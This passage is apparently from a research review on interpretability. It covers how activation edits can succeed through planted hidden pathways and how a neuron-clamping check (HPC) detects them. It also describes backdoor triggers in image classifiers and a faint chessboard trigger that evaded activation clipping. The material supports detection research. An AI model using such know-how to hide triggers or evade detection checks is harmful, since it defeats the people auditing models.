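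Making edits look more natural may not solve the problem either. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations, which researchers can use to move an edited activation back toward natural ones. Liu and Chen point out that this method also checks the activation only where the edit occurs. They did not test it, but the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism in their benchmark were already close to natural activations, so the correction might hardly change them.

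### Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges

Liu and Chen's own check, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines the layers after the edit. It needs natural prompts but no labels for which edits used a pathway:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
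2. Make the edit and note which answer the model gives.
3. Repeat the edit while holding every later neuron within its range for that answer. Clamp one layer at a time, so that each layer receives the clamped results of the layers before it.
4. Measure how much of the margin disappears.

If $LD_\Pi$ is the margin with the neurons clamped, then

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median}_{x \in D}\, |LD(x)|}.$$

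Suppose the typical margin on natural prompts is 4. If an edit produces a margin of 5 and clamping reduces it to 1, HPC is (5 − 1)/4, or 1. This means that activity outside the natural ranges contributes as much as a typical margin. An edit that changes only a direction that later layers ignore leaves the later neurons unchanged, so HPC is zero.

Clamping is more precise than the zeroing Melamed and colleagues used on optimized prompts, because it removes only the unusual part of a neuron's activity.

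HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on silent, hijack and distributed pathways. A check that measures how far activations in the later layers are from natural ones, without clamping them, scored between 0.57 and 0.94. Clamping helps because an unusual activation may not affect the answer. A stricter version of HPC, which clamps only neurons that are almost always inactive on natural prompts, scored between 0.51 and 0.77 on hijack and distributed pathways, because these pathways use neurons that are often active.

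The high scores result partly from the benchmark's design. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so clamping it to that range switches it off. Liu and Chen used nearly the same operation to label the interventions. They treat these three families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the informative test.

Individual scores are also imprecise. Each is an average over many versions of a modified model and depends on how Liu and Chen combined the results. When they ranked interventions within each version before pooling them, HPC's scores for GPT-2 on the gender task fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. Rerunning one GPT-2 version on a different graphics card lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and cut the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66. HPC still ranked well above the local-PCA distance in both analyses of GPT-2.

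### Pathways hidden in combinations of neurons

In-range pathways are much harder to detect. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 3 on natural prompts and always sum to 3. An edit that sets both to 3 produces a combination that never occurs on natural prompts, but each neuron stays within its range, so clamping changes nothing. HPC scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on such pathways in the three larger models. On GPT-2, it scored 0.94 on the agreement task but 0.54 on the gender task.

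A variant of HPC first projects each later layer's activation onto the surface through its 30 nearest natural activations for the same answer, then clamps the neurons. In the example, the projection would move (3, 3) to (1.5, 1.5), which does occur naturally. This variant scored 0.73 to 0.85 on in-range pathways in both Pythia models and on Qwen2.5-7B's agreement task. But it scored 0.57 on GPT-2's gender task and 0.48 on Qwen2.5-7B's, about the same as chance. The 0.48 is especially uncertain because only six of the 24 modified versions of Qwen2.5-7B had enough wrong-mechanism successes on that task to be scored.

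Compensation in later layers can also distort HPC. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict's margin. The paper also examined 81 later components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. Of these, 52 pushed harder against the verdict when the signal from the main neurons was stronger. Weakening the signal therefore also weakened the opposition, which preserved part of the margin.

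If clamping removes a pathway's signal and such an opposing component weakens in response, the margin will fall by less than the pathway contributed, and HPC will be too low. Liu and Chen warn that compensation can also make HPC too high. A moderate HPC is therefore a reason to trace the computation further rather than an exact measure of how much the model relied on the pathway.

### How often the search chose a planted pathway

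On the gender task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. The pathways dominated between 81% and 100% of its successes, depending on the model and family. In GPT-2, DAS produced the intended answer for 87% to 91% of examples, but the pathways dominated at least 90% of those successes. High interchange intervention accuracy was therefore not evidence that DAS had found the model's own mechanism.

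On the agreement task, GPT-2 has a strong natural signal, and the planted pathways dominated at most 7% of DAS's successes. The share was higher in the larger models, reaching 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, the share was only 6% to 25% with in-range pathways.

A direction learned without the planted pathways can still activate them if it is applied too strongly. Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the unmodified models, then added the pathways and applied the directions at up to four times their normal strength. On the gender task, the three more visible families still dominated 31% to 77% of the successes.

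These rates depend on how Liu and Chen built the pathways. They made the pathways easy to reach and gave them a large effect on the answer, so the results show what an optimizer does when a convenient shortcut exists, but not how often training creates one.

The researchers also ran a restricted search that could not use the direction found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. This restriction excludes most of the genuine signal, so a success may indicate the wrong mechanism. The search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples with the three more visible families, and the pathways dominated 76% to 100% of these successes. On the agreement task, it succeeded on 16% to 24% of examples in the Pythia models, but the pathways dominated only 20% to 51% of these successes. Some of the genuine signal for agreement probably lies outside the excluded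 directions.

### A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers

Liu and Chen then penalized the search for moving activations in the later MLP layers away from the space that natural activations for the intended answer occupy. On GPT-2's gender task, this lowered the success rate of unrestricted DAS from 94–98% to 87–89%, but cut the pathway-dominated share of the successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The search could have used the model's own mechanism without the penalty, but the penalty made that the better option.

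The penalty worked much less well when the search couldn't use the genuine directions, because it can only favor a natural solution that the search has access to. Restricted DAS's success rate fell from 66% to 17% with hijack pathways but only from 34.5% to 30% with distributed ones. Between 92% and 100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated.

The same could happen in a search for text. If no ordinary text of the required length activates a feature strongly, a penalty on unusual internal states would lower the score of an unnatural solution but might not eliminate it. Liu and Chen tested their penalty only on GPT-2, with edits in one layer and pathways two layers later.

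### What happened in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the original models, adding a third task in which the model names the person who receives something. An HPC above 1 means that activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than a typical margin. For full patches, mean-difference patches and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions had an HPC above 1 in any model or task.

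Even successes that looked suspicious often passed. In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when it had to avoid only the direction DAS had already found and one of the main directions of natural variation. None of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' argument that a genuine signal can extend over many directions, so success in an unexpected direction doesn't prove that a hidden pathway caused it.

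Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When the restricted search had to avoid one or four of the main directions, about 30% of its successes on the agreement task had an HPC above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively). On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from edits at the last token in layer 20, where only 2 of ordinary DAS's 808 successes had an HPC above 1. The edits pushed normally active neurons beyond their ranges, and in some cases that activity contributed about six times the typical margin.

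Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because without a planted pathway they can't confirm that the model reached its answer by an unnatural route. The edited activations also had local-PCA distances 2.5 to 7 times those of full patches at the same place. A check on distance from natural activations would have flagged these edits, though it failed to identify wrong-mechanism successes in the planted models.

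Liu and Chen tested how much the low rates elsewhere show by applying the same cutoff to successes in the planted models that were known to use the wrong mechanism. The cutoff caught 80% to 94% of those that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The near-absence of cases in unmodified models is therefore good evidence that standard edits on these tasks rarely depend on single neurons leaving their ranges, but almost no evidence about unusual combinations.

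The check can also miss effects in ways that the control doesn't measure. It clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss effects that work through attention. Many of the effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found worked this way. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen examined only every second MLP layer after the edit.

### From edits to optimized text

No published study appears to have run this kind of clamping test on text optimized to activate a feature in a language model. The nearest precedent comes from image classifiers with backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by training the classifier to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a particular trigger. In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) used 50 clean images to choose an upper limit for each unit's activation. They flagged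 an image as suspicious if applying these limits reduced the classifier's margin much more than it did on clean images.

This is close to what a test of optimized text needs, because the unusual activity comes from the input, not an edit. The limits alone reduced the success rate of five kinds of attack from at least 94% to under 5%. A faint chessboard pattern across the whole image still succeeded 26% of the time because it raised activations only slightly above their normal levels, so clipping had the same weakness as HPC. Clipping also reduced an unattacked classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 87.5%, so researchers have to measure how much clamping disrupts natural inputs before they interpret its effect on strange ones.

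Results from editing activations can't replace a test on text. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that adding a typical steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt produces exactly. The proof extends Nikolaou and colleagues' argument that different prompts produce different activations. It doesn't rule out a prompt that comes close, but text may be unable to activate a pathway that an edit can. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that popular steering methods don't reproduce the way a prompt changes activations, and that varying the edit's strength from token to token brings them closer.

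### Adapting the clamping test

A researcher could use the test on either side of the feature. To examine the upstream route, they would clamp neurons in the layers before the feature and measure how much of its activation disappears. To examine the downstream route, they would clamp neurons in the layers after it and measure the change in the prediction. For the upstream route, the equivalent of HPC would be

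$$\frac{\max(0,\; z - z_\Pi)}{\text{typical } z \text{ on natural text}},$$

where *z* is the feature's activation on the optimized text and $z_\Pi$ is its activation with the earlier neurons clamped. Suppose the refund feature reaches 6 on both a new customer complaint and the string of stray brackets, and 6 is also its typical activation. If clamping lowers these to 5.7 and 0.6, the losses are 0.05 and 0.9 (invented numbers). The string would then depend on unusual activity far more than the complaint does.

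Liu and Chen's procedure would need three changes. The first is in where clamping starts. They could start at the layer after the edit, because everything before the edit is natural. Optimized text has no edited site and can produce unusual activity in every layer and at every token. Clamping the earliest layers might erase a rare word, though, because neurons there often respond to the token itself. A researcher could try several starting layers and see where the activation begins to fall.

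The test would also have to cover many token positions. Liu and Chen's prompts follow fixed templates, so the last token always plays the same role. In optimized text, the fifth token may be a verb, half a word or a bracket. Natural ranges that combine all positions would be wide, so unusual activity might fall within them, while separate ranges for each position would mean comparing tokens with little in common. A reasonable compromise is to match natural texts by length, by the token at which the feature fires, and by distance from that token.

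Clamping many neurons at many positions will also change the model's activations on natural text. If GPT-2's ranges include 99.8% of natural values, about six of the 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer will fall outside their ranges at each token of a new natural text. Over 12 layers and 10 tokens, more than 700 values will be clamped. Liu and Chen estimated their ranges on the same prompts that they edited, which hides this effect. A researcher testing optimized text should also calculate the loss on natural passages not used to set the ranges, and count only losses well beyond those.

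The hardest change is defining "natural runs with the same output". Liu and Chen can collect all the prompts that lead to "she" because their tasks have two possible answers. But a feature's activation can take any value, and the next-word prediction covers the whole vocabulary. For the upstream test, the natural runs could be passages that activate the feature to about the same level. For the downstream test, these passages should also lead to similar predictions, such as a high probability of "refund".

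The choice of text used to set the ranges can decide the result. If the ranges come only from modern complaints, neurons that respond to old-fashioned language will exceed them on the request for guineas, and the test may wrongly flag a real trigger. If the ranges come from a whole corpus, the list that begins "oboe gravel Tuesday" may pass, because each of the 35 unrelated features it activates is ordinary in some text. Only their combination is unusual, as with an in-range pathway. Projecting onto nearby natural activations might detect the combination, but Liu and Chen's results suggest that this works only for some models and tasks.

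A neuron's normal range is also hard to estimate when a feature has few corpus examples. Estimating the most extreme 0.1% of the neuron's values requires well over a thousand passages. With 50 passages, the range would run from the lowest value to the highest, and many new natural passages would fall outside it. Newly written passages that activate the feature could enlarge the set.

Researchers should run a positive control with text before trusting the test. Liu and Chen's planted units are inactive only on templated benchmark prompts, so ordinary writing might activate some of them. A researcher could instead set each unit's threshold above every value seen in a large corpus and connect the unit to the refund feature, so that switching it on raises the feature's activation. The researcher would first have to find at least one text that activates each pathway, because the search might fail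 to reach some of the units. They would then run EPO with and without its fluency penalty, clamp the planted units off, and record how much the feature's activation falls on each text. This would measure directly whether the fluency penalty keeps the search away from a planted pathway, and whether clamping identifies the texts that use one.
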